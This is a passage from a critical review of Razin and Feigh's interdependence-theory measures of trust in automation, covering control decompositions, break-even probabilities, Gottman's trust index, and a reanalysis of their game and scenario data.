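- A₂₂ − A₁₂ = BC − RC
- A₁₁ − A₂₂ = FC + RC
- A₂₁ − A₁₂ = FC − RC

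Improvement requires A₁₁ − A₂₁ and A₁₁ − A₂₂ to be positive. Exposure requires A₂₂ − A₁₂ and A₂₁ − A₁₂ to be positive. The two conditions therefore hold exactly when all four right-hand sides are positive. BC + RC and BC − RC are both positive exactly when BC is larger than the size of RC, ignoring its sign, and the same goes for FC. So exposure and improvement hold if and only if

FC > |RC| and BC > |RC|.

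Razin and Feigh prove in an appendix that the original conditions imply these inequalities. The converse follows from the identities, so a researcher can use either version to identify the same tables.

The trustee's conduct (partner control) and whether the two choices match (joint control) must each affect the trustor's payoff more than her own choice alone does. If joint control is too small, one of her options is at least as good as the other whatever the trustee does, so she has no reason to predict what the trustee will do. If partner control is too small, either trusting someone who honours her trust is no better for her than declining to trust someone who would have betrayed it, or trusting someone who betrays it is no worse than declining to trust someone who would have honoured it.

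People in the Alice and Bob study usually saw trust when Alice's fate depended on Bob alone, but these cases don't meet Wagner's conditions for trust. The conditions require joint control to be greater than own control, and both are zero in these stories. Partner control is high, and most participants apparently thought that was enough.

The same requirement rules out the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. In Wildschut and Insko's version, the other player's choice changes a player's payoff by 40 on average, the player's own choice changes it by 20 in favour of competing, and joint control is zero. Someone who cooperates in this game may be generous or principled, but by these conditions she isn't trusting, because she would have done better to compete even if she were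 sure her partner would cooperate.

Similarly, the trustee's B₁₁ − B₁₂ equals its own control plus its joint control, so the trustee is tempted exactly when that sum is negative. Razin and Feigh give a different test, in which the trustee's partner control exceeds both its own control and its joint control. That test compares betraying trust with not receiving it. Under the regulator's fine, for example, the company gets 10 by testing and 5 by skimping, so it has no temptation. It still meets Razin and Feigh's test, because its partner control is 7.5 and the other two values are each 2.5.

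### When trusting pays

The three numbers also give the trustor's expected gain from trusting. If *p* is the chance that the trustee behaves well, she gains A₁₁ − A₂₁ by trusting a good trustee and loses A₂₂ − A₁₂ by trusting a bad one. Using the identities, her expected gain is

*p*(BC + RC) − (1 − *p*)(BC − RC) = RC + (2*p* − 1)BC.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability in terms of control:

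*p* = ½ − RC/(2BC).

For the driver in Kreps's game, that is ½ − 2.5/15, or one third, as before.

At *p* = ½ the term with BC vanishes, so own control equals what the trustor would gain by trusting someone who was as likely to betray her as not. This gives payoff commitment (Razin and Feigh's "commitment") a fairly concrete meaning, but it doesn't suit most machines. A driver considering a car that fails once in ten thousand journeys has little use for knowing what she would do if it failed on half of them.

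Partner control does not appear in the formula because a careful company benefits the driver in some ways whether or not she subscribes, and those benefits cannot make subscribing the better choice. This holds only if her choice does not affect the company's conduct. If the company tested more carefully because people had subscribed, *p* would differ between her two options and partner control would matter.

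Razin and Feigh present the break-even probability as a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which neither party can do better by changing its choice alone, and say that it holds only if the trustee is rational. They are right to be cautious about using it to predict the trustee's behavior. But to use it as a threshold, the trustor only needs to have an estimate of *p* and care about her average payoff, so it applies even if the trustee is irrational or is an object such as a brake pedal.

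### The automated car

Razin and Feigh's main example is a driver who can let an automated car drive or switch to manual. Her payoffs include feelings as well as practical consequences. She gets 50 if she trusts the car and it works, and −100 if she trusts it and it fails. If she switches to manual, she gets −50 when the car would have worked, because she regrets an accident it would have avoided, and 30 when it was faulty.

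The average of the four payoffs is −17.5. Each payoff equals this average plus or minus half the value of each kind of control.

| | Average | Own control | Partner control | Joint control | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts, car sound | −17.5 | −7.5 | +17.5 | +57.5 | 50 |
| Trusts, car faulty | −17.5 | −7.5 | −17.5 | −57.5 | −100 |
| Drives herself, car sound | −17.5 | +7.5 | +17.5 | −57.5 | −50 |
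| Drives herself, car faulty | −17.5 | +7.5 | −17.5 | +57.5 | 30 |

Razin and Feigh divide each party's payoffs by that party's most extreme payoff, which is 100 here. The driver's own control is then −0.15, her partner control 0.35 and her joint control 1.15. Partner control and joint control are both larger than the 0.15 magnitude of her own control, so this is a trust situation. Her payoff depends mostly on whether her choice matches the car's condition.

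Her break-even probability is ½ + 0.15/2.3, or about 0.565. If she thinks the car has a 97% chance of driving safely, she should let it drive.

The example illustrates the arithmetic well, but its threshold of 0.565 is a poor guide to how safe a car must be. At that threshold the driver would accept a car that failed on four journeys in ten, which no real driver would do. The threshold is so low because the loss from a catastrophic failure is only twice the gain from a good journey. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 99.9%. The payoff for regret also lowers the threshold, because it assumes that driving herself when the car is sound leads to an accident, although nearly all manual journeys end without one. If an ordinary manual journey is worth 0 to her, the threshold rises from 0.565 to 0.72.

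The car's payoffs in Razin and Feigh's example are inconsistent. In the text, the car, or its manufacturer, gets 30 for honouring trust and −50 for betraying it. If the driver takes the wheel, the manufacturer gets 20 when the car is sound, because people will notice that manual drivers crash more, and −10 when it is faulty. Dividing these payoffs by 50 gives the middle column below, but the paper prints the right-hand column, which follows only if the 20 is −20. Razin and Feigh use +20 in the text both when they state the payoff and when they work out the self-interested prediction.

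| Car's side | With +20, as in the text | As printed, which needs −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Own control | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Partner control | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Joint control | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The change reverses the sign of partner control. With +20, the manufacturer does slightly worse on average when drivers trust the car, and with −20 it does slightly better. But in both cases, the manufacturer's incentive to honour trust once drivers have given it is 1.6, the sum of own control and joint control.

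Dividing by the most extreme payoff is meant to make trustors comparable. It removes differences in scale, such as whether payoffs are recorded in dollars or cents, but not differences in where zero lies. Suppose the driver receives a refund worth 100 whatever happens. Her reasons for choosing stay the same, but her most extreme payoff is now 150, so her own control changes from −0.15 to −0.10 and her joint control from 1.15 to 0.77. The break-even probability does not change, because it is a ratio in which the divisor cancels. But the results of any study that puts the control values themselves into a statistical model depend partly on what its designers counted as zero.

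### Gottman's trust index

The psychologist John Gottman, who studied intimate couples, wanted a measure of trust that did not assume rational partners. Razin and Feigh simplify his index from three possible actions per person to two and express it in terms of control:

Trust index = (A₁₁ − A₂₂)/(A₁₁ + A₂₁ − A₁₂ − A₂₂) = ½ + RC/(2FC).

The driver in the car example has an index of ½ − 0.15/0.7, or about 0.29. The index lies between 0 and 1 for any table that meets the conditions for trust, because partner control in such a table is larger than the size of own control.

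The formula resembles the one for the break-even probability, except that partner control replaces joint control and the sign is reversed. They differ because the break-even probability assumes that the trustee is equally likely to behave well whatever the trustor does. Razin and Feigh show that the index follows from assuming instead that the trustee *mismatches* the trustor's choice with some probability *q*. It betrays her with probability *q* if she trusts it, and would have behaved well with probability *q* if she declines. She then does better on average by trusting as long as *q* is below the index. For an index of 0.29, the car must mismatch her choice less than 29% of the time.

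This assumption makes sense for couples, because people often behave better when their partners trust them and worse when they don't. It makes much less sense for a car, because the soundness of its software depends on work done before the driver got in, and her decision to take the wheel does not make the software worse. The break-even probability rests on an assumption that is more realistic for most machines. A machine that adapts to its user might be an exception, as might a company that invests in safety only when enough people subscribe.

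Razin and Feigh describe trust as freely given when the index is above one half and as forced or coerced when it is below. By that rule, incentives coerce their driver into trusting her car. But an index below one half means only that own control is negative, so she would decline the car if it were as likely to fail as to work. Most sensible people would do the same, and they are not being coerced when they accept a more reliable car.

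Gottman found that couples with a higher index were more emotionally attuned and physiologically calmer when interviewed about their relationship, and that the trusted partner was more open and less negative. This is some evidence that the index reflects some aspect of trust between intimate partners. We would need separate evidence to know whether it predicts trust in strangers or machines.

### Better and worse alternatives

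A driver who declines one automated car may be able to take another, or a train. Thibaut and Kelley called the value of such options the comparison level for alternatives, which is the lowest payoff a person will accept before looking elsewhere. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult later linked it to commitment, finding that people become more invested in a relationship as they discount the alternatives. In *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation*, Razin and Feigh (2019) extended interdependence theory to trust in automation. In their 2021 paper, they credit that work with building alternatives into the payoff table.

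The step amounts to adding the value of the alternative, *c*, to both of the trustor's payoffs for declining. Her own control falls by exactly *c*, because declining is now worth *c* more on average. Her partner control and joint control do not change, because she gets the extra *c* whether or not the trustee is trustworthy. It follows that

- the break-even probability rises by *c*/(2BC), and
- the trust index falls by *c*/(2FC).

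If the driver in the car example has an alternative worth 0.1 (10 in the original units), her own control falls from −0.15 to −0.25.

| | No alternative | Alternative worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own control | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Break-even probability | 0.565 | 0.61 |
| Trust index | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Razin and Feigh write in one passage that strong alternatives lower the break-even value, but in their formula and another sentence in the paper, strong alternatives raise it. It must rise, because someone with a good alternative should demand more of the car.

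The index falls by half while the break-even probability hardly moves, because the driver's partner control is less than a third of her joint control. If the alternative is worth more than 0.2, declining a faulty car has a higher payoff than a good automated journey. The index is then negative, and Razin and Feigh would no longer call the situation one of trust. But the index is a poor guide to the driver's choice in such cases. If she is 97% sure of the car, she still does better by letting it drive, because she would rarely receive the large payoff for declining a faulty one.

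Wagner's risk formula ignores the payoff for declining. Putting alternatives into the table also fixes this problem. When the rival firm offers the driver in Kreps's game a journey worth 9, her own control drops from 2.5 to −6.5 and her break-even probability rises from one third to 93%, which explains why she now declines.

The alternatives can also be worse than nothing, as when every other way home is dangerous. Then *c* is negative, own control rises, and the trustor should accept a less reliable partner. In the car example, once *c* falls below −0.5, she is better off having her trust betrayed than declining needlessly, and the index exceeds 1. This is one way to model the people in the smoke-filled corridor who saw no exit except the one the robot pointed to. By Razin and Feigh's rule, an index above 1 means there is no trust interaction, which fits Wagner's view that such people rely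 on the robot without trusting it.

Razin and Feigh instead read the same case as coerced over-trust, and suggest that it explains the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already spent on it. They argue that carrying on is rational here because the person has given up other opportunities along the way. That is true if those opportunities are gone. But the fallacy concerns people who carry on even though better options are still open. Their comparison level for alternatives is high, so under the model they should leave.

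### An older condition for trust

Long before anyone applied these formulas to robots, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. In an essay on how trust spreads and shrinks in societies, Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, lets *P* be the chance that the trustee is trustworthy, *G* what the trustor stands to gain and *L* what she stands to lose. A rational trustor with no particular liking or dislike for risk should trust if

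*P*/(1 − *P*) > *L*/*G*.

He restated the condition in 1990, in the version that later authors usually cite. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) describes how Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren then rewrote it using the payoffs in Kreps's game, which turns it into the break-even probability.

Gottman's index belongs to the same family, although Razin and Feigh do not draw the connection. It takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that declining is worth the same to the trustor whatever the trustee would have done, so that A₂₁ and A₂₂ have a single value A₂. Then FC and BC are equal, since both reduce to ½(A₁₁ − A₁₂), and

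Trust index = ½ + RC/(2BC) = 1 − (½ − RC/(2BC)) = 1 − break-even probability.

In Coleman's terms, *G* is A₁₁ − A₂ and *L* is A₂ − A₁₂. The index is therefore *G*/(*G* + *L*), and his condition becomes *P* > 1 − index. The driver in Kreps's game has an index of two thirds and should subscribe if the chance of proper testing is above one third.

Nearly all laboratory trust games give the trustor a single payoff for declining, so in those games the index adds no information to Coleman's ratio of loss to gain. It can add information only when regret or satisfaction makes the two payoffs for declining differ. This happens in the car example, where one minus the break-even probability is 0.435 and the index is 0.29.

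The link also shows that the index measures the stakes and not the trustor's confidence. In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner called a merchant bank in London because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, with nothing in writing. Coleman says only that the bank's gain from the shipowner's future business was hard to calculate, but suppose the bank expected to make £2,000. The index would then be about 0.01, and the manager should have lent the money only if he was more than 99% sure of getting it back. He evidently was, so someone can trust a great deal even when the trust index is close to zero.

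James makes two criticisms of Coleman's model that also help in judging its successors. The first is that the model leaves out alternatives to trusting, such as buying insurance or monitoring the trustee at some cost. The comparison level for alternatives partly addresses this, but it assigns the alternative the same value whether or not the trustee is trustworthy. Monitoring is often worth more when the trustee is untrustworthy, and a value that varied in this way would change partner control and joint control as well as own control.

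His other complaint is that the model does not explain where the probability comes from, and Razin and Feigh do not explain it either. Gottman's index avoids the problem only by leaving the probability out, which is a large omission in the banker's case. The banker made his living by gathering information about shipowners, and Coleman argues that trustors seek information to move their estimate of *P* well above or below the threshold, so that they can be confident either way.

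### Commitment or incentive?

A trustor has reason to care whether a trustee is committed to treating her well, but payoff commitment is narrower than that. In most trust games, the trustee's payoff does not depend on its conduct if the trustor declines. Its own control and its joint control then both equal ½(B₁₁ − B₁₂), which is half of what it gains by honouring trust rather than betraying it, or half its temptation with the sign reversed. Razin and Feigh acknowledge that commitment and the incentive to cooperate are the same number in such games, so one cannot tell from the data which of them matters to the trustor.

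The trustee's own control and its joint control can differ only if its conduct affects its payoff even when nobody trusts it. Own control minus joint control is exactly B₂₁ − B₂₂, the trustee's gain from being trustworthy when nobody trusts it. A manufacturer might have such a gain if it took pride in making sound software even if customers never switched it on, or if regulators inspected every car regardless of use. The formula treats these two cases alike, although pride sounds like commitment and inspection like an incentive. In 10 of the 34 everyday scenarios that Razin and Feigh wrote, the difference was negative, meaning the trustee did worse by being trustworthy when nobody trusted it.

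In Kreps's game, a regulator's fine and the managers' concern for the driver can give the company the same own control. With neither, its own control is −2.5. A fine of 10 for skimping raises it to 2.5. If there is no fine but the managers count each unit of the driver's payoff as two thirds of a unit of their own, testing is worth 16⅔ to them and skimping 11⅔, so own control is again 2.5. A driver who knew only the company's own control could not tell whether she was relying on the regulator or on the managers' concern for her.

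Wildschut and Insko call the same quantity, a player's control over their own outcomes, "personal power". They had 398 students play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or of a version in which one side had more power. Players whose own choice changed their payoff by 40 competed more than those whose choice changed it by 20. In these games, a player's control over their own payoff favours competing, so Razin and Feigh would describe the more powerful players as less committed to cooperating, though it is simpler to say that they had more to gain by competing.

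Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, explains that Kelley understood commitment through the way people reweight payoffs. A man who hates cleaning may clean the flat anyway because it matters to his partner. Kelley thought that partners discover one another's lasting attitudes when one goes out of their way for the other like this, and that love and commitment were "conceivable only in relation to transformational phenomena", his term for this reweighting.

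Razin and Feigh's tables already include feelings such as regret, so any reweighting has happened before they calculate own control. They could recover the reweighting by measuring the payoffs both as the situation sets them and as the parties see them, then comparing the two. If a company faced a heavy fine, the payoffs set by the situation would already favour testing its updates. Its payoff commitment would be high, but its testing would give the driver almost no evidence of commitment in Kelley's sense, because a company that didn't care about her would test too.

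## How well do these numbers predict who trusts?

Razin and Feigh tested their measures on two data sets. One came from games that students had played for money ten years earlier, and the other from their own experiment, in which people read short scenarios and decided whether to trust a person or a machine. The interdependence measures did better than the self-interested prediction on both, though by less than the paper's most striking figures suggest.

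### A contest between theories

The games come from *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* (Ert, Erev and Roth, 2011), a contest to find out which theories best predict how people treat each other when money is at stake. All 240 games have the same form. The first player can opt out, which gives each player a fixed payoff, or opt in and let the second player choose between two outcomes. The payoffs are close to random and range from a loss of $8 to a gain of $8. The organisers published the results of 120 games so that entrants could fit their models, and withheld the results of the other 120 until after the deadline.

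At a Harvard laboratory, 116 students played the published games. Each played 60 of them, with a new partner every time and no news of how any game had turned out. The second players chose without knowing whether the first had opted in, so every game has a full record of what they would have done. One game, picked at random at the end, counted for money. (Razin and Feigh credit these students with all 240 games, but other participants played the second 120.)

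Most of the games do not involve trust. Razin and Feigh kept only those that met the exposure and improvement conditions, meaning that the first player's payoff for opting out lies between the two payoffs they could get by opting in. That left 47 games for fitting models and 59 for testing them. They also kept games in which the trustee had no temptation to betray, to see whether temptation mattered.

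They scored each model by its mean squared error. For each game, they took the difference between the predicted share of trustors who would trust and the share who did, and squared it. They then averaged the squares over the games. The square root of this average is roughly how far off a model's predictions typically were.

| Model | Trustors, 47 fitting games | Trustors, 59 new games | Typical miss on new games | Trustees, 59 new games |
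|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 0.1288 | 0.0432 | 21 points | 0.0065 |
| Seven strategies | 0.0802 | 0.0373 | 19 points | 0.0077 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.0336 | 0.0229 | 15 points | 0.0071 |
| Linear regression with interdependence measures | 0.0183 | 0.0218 | 15 points | 0.0069 |
| Boosted trees with interdependence measures | 0.0052 | 0.0141 | 12 points | 0.0077 |

Inequality aversion is the theory that people dislike ending up with more or less than their partner. The seven-strategies model assumes that people follow one of several simple rules, such as maximising the joint payoff or helping whoever is worse off. Boosted trees are a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Two other fairness models had larger errors on the new games (0.0509 and 0.0626) than a model of plain self-interest.

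The boosted trees clearly predicted trustors best, but they had fitted some noise. Each fitting game had only about 29 first players, so chance alone would give even a perfect model an error of about 0.005 on those games. The boosted trees' error was hardly higher than that, and it almost tripled on the new games. The new games seem to have been easier to predict, since the self-interested prediction has no fitted parameters and its error was two thirds lower on them.

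### What the trustors responded to

The trustee's own control, which Razin and Feigh call its commitment, and the trust index provided most of the predictive power in both the linear regression and the boosted trees. In these games, commitment equals the trustee's joint control. The regression also had a baseline of 0.423, which Razin and Feigh interpret as a general leaning towards trust. The two partner-control terms were on the border of statistical significance.

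The trustee's own control came first in the boosted trees. When it was above −0.12, meaning that the trustee had at most a weak reason to betray, the trust index alone indicated whether people would trust. People often trusted even when the index was below one half. Razin and Feigh conclude that trustors will overcome their own reluctance if partner control is about 2.7 times as large as their negative own control, which corresponds to an index of about 0.31. With a single payoff for opting out, the index is one minus the break-even probability, so people were willing to trust when breaking even required the trustee to behave well up to about 69% of the time.

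Two of the games show what these numbers add to the self-interested prediction.

| | Game 109 | Game 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor opts out | Trustor $1, trustee −$2 | Trustor $7, trustee $7 |
| Trustee honours trust | Trustor $6, trustee $6 | Trustor $8, trustee −$1 |
| Trustee betrays trust | Trustor −$3, trustee $7 | Trustor −$1, trustee −$7 |
| Self-interested prediction | Nobody trusts | Everyone trusts |
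| Trustors who trusted | 50% | 14% |

In game 109, the trustee gains only $1 by betraying. Its own control, divided by its most extreme payoff, is −0.07, and the index is 0.56, so both numbers favour trust. In game 85, the trustee loses $6 by betraying, but the trustor risks $8 to gain $1, and the index is only 0.11. The prediction based on self-interest is badly wrong for both games because it doesn't account for how strong the temptation is or how much the trustor would lose if she misjudged the trustee.

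Razin and Feigh say their measures capture "overtrust", meaning trust beyond what the payoffs justify for selfish players. But in the 47 fitting games, the larger problem was too little trust. The table below is calculated from the results Ert and colleagues published for each game.

| Trustee's position | Games | Trustors who trusted | Trustees who honoured trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by betraying | 21 | 17% | 7% |
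| Gets the same either way | 7 | 47% | 78% |
| Gains by honouring | 19 | 65% | 97% |

People trusted tempted trustees more than the payoffs justified. But about 70% of the self-interested prediction's squared error came from games where fewer people trusted than predicted. Some of the people who opted out of these games may have been considerate rather than wary. In game 85, opting in would have cost the trustee at least $8, and a kind trustor might have opted out for that reason alone.

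Trustees were much easier to predict. They nearly always took the larger payoff, and across all 120 published games their choices had a correlation of 0.98 with the self-interested prediction, compared with 0.88 for the first players. Only three of the models Razin and Feigh tried predicted trustees better than self-interest on the new games, and the best reduced the error from 0.0065 to 0.0051. After self-interest, the most useful predictor was a wish to help the player who was worse off, which mattered most when the trustee already had reason to honour trust. The interdependence measures added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

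### Is it interdependence that improves the prediction?

A trustor who cared only about money, but was unsure whether the trustee did too, would look at the same two numbers that mattered most. The trustee's own control measures how strong its reason to betray her is, and the index measures how sure of the trustee she needs to be. Self-interest and uncertainty could therefore explain the results without a special theory of commitment.

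The self-interested prediction is at a disadvantage because it allows only for everyone trusting or no one trusting. Replacing "everyone" with 65% and "no one" with 20%, the average rates in the two groups of fitting games, lowers its error on those games to about 0.037. The linear regression's error of 0.0183 is still much lower, but the change closes most of the gap without using any interdependence measures.

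The inequality-aversion model supports the same conclusion. It allows for random variation in people's choices, and when Ert and colleagues fitted it to all 120 games, the estimated dislike of inequality was close to zero. This left roughly a model of self-interest with some random variation. Razin and Feigh refitted the model to the trust games, so their version may give inequality more weight, but a narrow lead over it may still largely be a narrow lead over self-interest with random variation.

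The linear regression's error is only slightly lower than inequality aversion's, at 0.0218 against 0.0229, and with 59 games a difference that small could easily be due to chance. It also depends on which measures are included. Razin and Feigh report that dropping the trustor's partner control lowered the regression's error from 0.0244 to 0.0218, so with partner control left in, the regression does slightly worse than inequality aversion. Since 0.0218 is the error on the new games, they seem to have used those games both to choose the model and to test it.

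Razin and Feigh's comparison also isn't a fair test of the strongest rival, the seven-strategies model, which was the best of the organisers' own models in the original contest. Its error there was 0.0121 across all 120 published games. Even if all of that error had come from the 47 trust games, the average for those games would be only 0.031. Razin and Feigh report 0.0802 after refitting the model, which should have reduced the error, so their version must differ from the original in some way. Their comparison also leaves out the winning entries, although the organisers had published the top 15 results.

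The boosted trees' lead is more convincing, and these problems do not eliminate it. But they were the best of about ten methods, so some of that lead is probably luck. The contest was designed to prevent this by making entrants commit to a model before they saw the results, but Razin and Feigh worked ten years later with all the results available.

They acknowledge two other limits. The first is that the trust index and the trustor's own control had a correlation of 0.97, so the data could not show which mattered. They tried the models with each and kept the index because it gave stronger results. The games therefore don't show that the trustor's own commitment is unimportant. The second is that opting out has a single payoff, which merges the trustee's commitment with its joint gain. Razin and Feigh designed their own experiment partly to avoid this.

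### Thirty-four scenarios

The contest also involved no machines. The 34 scenarios in Razin and Feigh's own experiment covered nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, lost time and loss of privacy. Some scenarios had human trustees, such as a friend suggesting a route around traffic or classmates dividing up work. Others had machines, such as a dating app, an automated car or a military drone that identifies enemies.

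Sixty people, recruited online in March 2021, each judged eight scenarios, half with human trustees and half with machines. For each scenario, they read a story and a payoff table, then said whether they would trust the trustee. The payoffs were randomly generated and differed between participants. Even when the participant declined to trust, the payoffs depended on whether the trustee was trustworthy, so all three kinds of control could be measured separately for both parties. A program made the choices for every trustee, including the human ones, following the self-interested prediction with some random variation.

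Razin and Feigh used a decision tree to see what the participants had responded to. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions about their numbers, and the questions nearest the top usually separate the cases best. The top question in this tree was about the trustor's joint control, or what she stood to gain from cooperation. The next questions were about the trustee's own control and then the trust index. Using these three measures, the tree classified about 70% of the choices correctly. The trustor's partner control was the least useful measure by itself, although it is part of the index.

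This order makes some sense even if the trustor considers only her expected payoff. If she thinks the trustee is more likely than not to behave well, her expected gain from trusting rises with her joint control. The tree also placed the trustee's own control above its joint control, which is the only evidence in either dataset that the two have different effects.

### Why 100% accuracy means little

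One method in the paper identified every participant's decision correctly from the interdependence measures alone. It classifies each case by looking for the most similar cases in the data, but the data included the case being classified, so the closest match was the case itself. The method could therefore get a perfect score without finding any relationship between the measures and trust.

Cross-validation is a fairer test. The researcher divides the data into several parts, fits the model to all but one, and counts its errors on the part left out. She repeats this until each part has been left out once. Razin and Feigh ran this test too.

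| Model | Error on data already seen | Cross-validated error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.51 |
| Self-interest plus kindness (Charness and Rabin) | 0.442 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| Binomial regression | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine | 0.079 | 0.387 | 0.66 |
| Single decision tree | 0.117 | 0.419 | 0.58 |
| Nearest matches | 0 | 0.379 | 0.62 |

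An error of 0.348 means the best model got about 35 of every 100 decisions wrong, while the self-interested prediction got about 45 wrong. The nearest-match method went from no errors to 38 in 100. Razin and Feigh acknowledge that errors were much higher in this test, and they base their case for the measures on their models still doing better.

Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many people chose to trust. If 60% did, a rule that always answered "trust" would be wrong only 40% of the time. The area under the curve avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen decision to trust a higher score than a randomly chosen decision not to trust, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The self-interested prediction scored 0.51, barely better than guessing for these scenarios. The best models reached about 0.70, so the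 interdependence measures help somewhat to predict who will trust, but they leave much unexplained.

The single decision tree did poorly on both measures. Its cross-validated error was about the same as that of Charness and Rabin's older theory, and its area under the curve was slightly lower. This is the tree that ranked the trustor's joint control first, the trustee's commitment second and the trust index third. The 70% figure for those three predictors also seems to come from the data used to fit the tree. The ranking is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

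When Razin and Feigh simplified the binomial regression, they dropped all the older predictors except the self-interested prediction, so the best model was not purely an interdependence model. They also adjusted this regression to minimise its cross-validated error, then used the same error to judge it, so 0.348 is probably somewhat optimistic.

The results are also uncertain because only 60 people took part, making eight decisions each. If all 480 decisions were independent, the margin of error around 0.348 would be about four percentage points either way. But a cautious person is likely to be cautious in all eight scenarios, so these decisions contain less information than 480 decisions from different people, and the true margin is wider. Even with a wider margin, the advantage over the self-interested prediction is probably too large to be due to chance, but the seven-point advantage over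 Charness and Rabin's theory might not be.

### Why were the scenarios harder to predict?

Razin and Feigh give several reasons why accuracy was lower in the scenarios than in the contest. Participants in the scenarios had to divide their attention between a story and a table. Some found the table confusing, and the researchers suggest longer training. The scenario participants also came from the general public, while the students in the contest were used to reading payoff tables.

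Another reason they mention, that the models had to predict something different, probably explains a good deal. In the contest, a model had to predict what share of the players would trust in each game. For the scenarios, it had to predict each person's choice, which is much harder because people facing identical payoffs often choose differently. Even someone who knew exactly what share of players had trusted in each of the 47 fitting games, and always guessed the majority choice, would be wrong about 23% of the individual decisions. The self-interested prediction would be wrong about 27% of them, so no model based on payoffs alone could have improved on it by more than four percentage points.

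In the contest, the interdependence measures greatly improved predictions of *how many* people would trust, but they may have improved predictions of whether a particular person would trust only slightly. Group predictions are what a company needs to estimate how many drivers will subscribe to hands-off driving, but a car's software has to predict whether its current driver is about to take over.

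The use of payoff tables limits both sets of results. Most of Razin and Feigh's participants said they paid more attention to the table than to the story, especially as they went through more scenarios. The table listed what the trustee stood to gain from each choice. A real driver would have to guess what her carmaker gains from thorough testing, and she may never think about it. The experiments therefore show that people respond to a trustee's incentives when they can read them in a table, but leave open whether people notice those incentives on their own.

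### Humans and machines

The self-interested prediction was wrong about 40% of decisions to trust humans and 49% of decisions to trust machines. The binomial regression was wrong about 31% of each. Razin and Feigh take the similarity as evidence that trust in machines works much like trust in people, so one model can describe both.

The comparison does not show this, however, because the regression seems to have been fitted separately to each group of scenarios. The error for all the scenarios together was 0.348, which is higher than the error for either group and could not happen if a single fitted regression had produced all three figures. Two separately fitted regressions can be equally accurate while giving the measures different weights. For example, people might attend mainly to incentives when deciding whether to trust a human, but to their own possible losses when deciding whether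 to trust a machine. A better test would be to fit a model to the human scenarios and see how well it predicted the machine ones. The errors were also calculated on the same data used to fit the models.

Razin and Feigh discuss a rival explanation that would separate trust in people from trust in robots. In experiments by the psychologist David Dunning and colleagues, people's decisions to trust a stranger were closer to what they felt they *should* do than to what they wanted to do. They seemed to trust partly out of respect, to avoid implying that the other person had a bad character. Few people would have that concern about a satnav. Razin and Feigh accept that if Dunning is right, trust in robots would need a completely separate theory. They think it more likely that the two overlap heavily, and they leave the question to future experiments.

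One such experiment would give people the same payoff tables whether the trustee was a human or a machine. If respect matters, people should trust the human more often, even though every measure of control is the same. Razin and Feigh's experiment could not isolate this effect because the stories differed as well as the trustees.

### Has anyone repeated the studies?

As of December 2026, no other researchers appear to have replicated either study or tested the measures on new data. This is a significant gap because the model has so many possible versions. The contest analysis would be fairly easy to repeat, since the games and choices are public. The most useful replication would fix the formula in advance, using only the trustee's own control and the trust index, and then test it on games not used to develop it.

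More recent game-theoretic work has taken different approaches. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) focuses on what a party can do to elicit trust, and *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) simulates a warehouse worker and a collaborative robot picking orders together.

Two versions of the warehouse simulation defined success differently, the first in a way that resembled joint control and the second in a way that resembled partner control. In the first, an interaction succeeded if the worker's effort matched the robot's level of help. The simulated worker saved energy whenever the robot helped, so the model recorded a mismatch and trust collapsed. In the second, an interaction succeeded if the robot's action reduced the worker's fatigue, however hard the worker was trying. Trust then rose and stayed high. This result came from changing a definition in a program, so it is not evidence about real workers.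 But it suggests that Razin and Feigh's ranking, with joint control at the top and partner control at the bottom, may not apply to jobs in which a machine's help is useful whatever the person does.

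## Does a robot's perceived commitment make people trust it more?

In Razin and Feigh's data, people were more willing to trust a partner with high payoff commitment, meaning one whose own payoff favoured honouring that trust. But a driver who asks whether a carmaker is committed to her safety usually means something else. Psychologists and philosophers use "commitment" in three other ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about another.

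### Investment, promise and felt obligation

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult wanted to know why people stay in relationships, including unhappy ones. Her investment model, which she built on interdependence theory around 1980, explains a person's commitment by how satisfied she is, how much she has put in that she would lose by leaving, and how good her alternatives are. In its simplest form,

commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives.

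Someone can therefore be highly committed to a partner whose company she no longer enjoys, because they share a house and she has nowhere better to go. The formula doesn't require her to think her partner is trustworthy.

A promise is an obligation that one party takes on towards another. In the standard philosophical account, which Michael and Salice (2016) give in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, the obligation arises when one person assures another that she will do something and the other acknowledges it. For example, if Susie tells Jennifer that she will pick up the children from school and Jennifer accepts, Susie is obliged to pick them up.

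Michael and Salice are more interested in the *sense* of commitment, which can arise without a promise and comes in degrees. In one of their examples, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together every afternoon until one day Polly doesn't turn up. Polly never agreed to come, but after two or three years she would probably feel she owed Pam an explanation. She would feel this more strongly if Pam had stopped bringing her own lighter, or had to climb five flights of stairs to get there. In general, when one person's goal needs another's contribution, the contributor feels committed to the extent that the other's expectation motivates her.

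| Meaning of commitment | Who is committed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Usually the trustor | The driver has sold her old car, so giving up the new one would cost her a lot |
| Promise | Usually the trustee | The company has told her that it will test every update |
| Sense of commitment | Either | She keeps watching the road because she feels that the car is relying on her, or she senses that the car will do its part because she needs it to |

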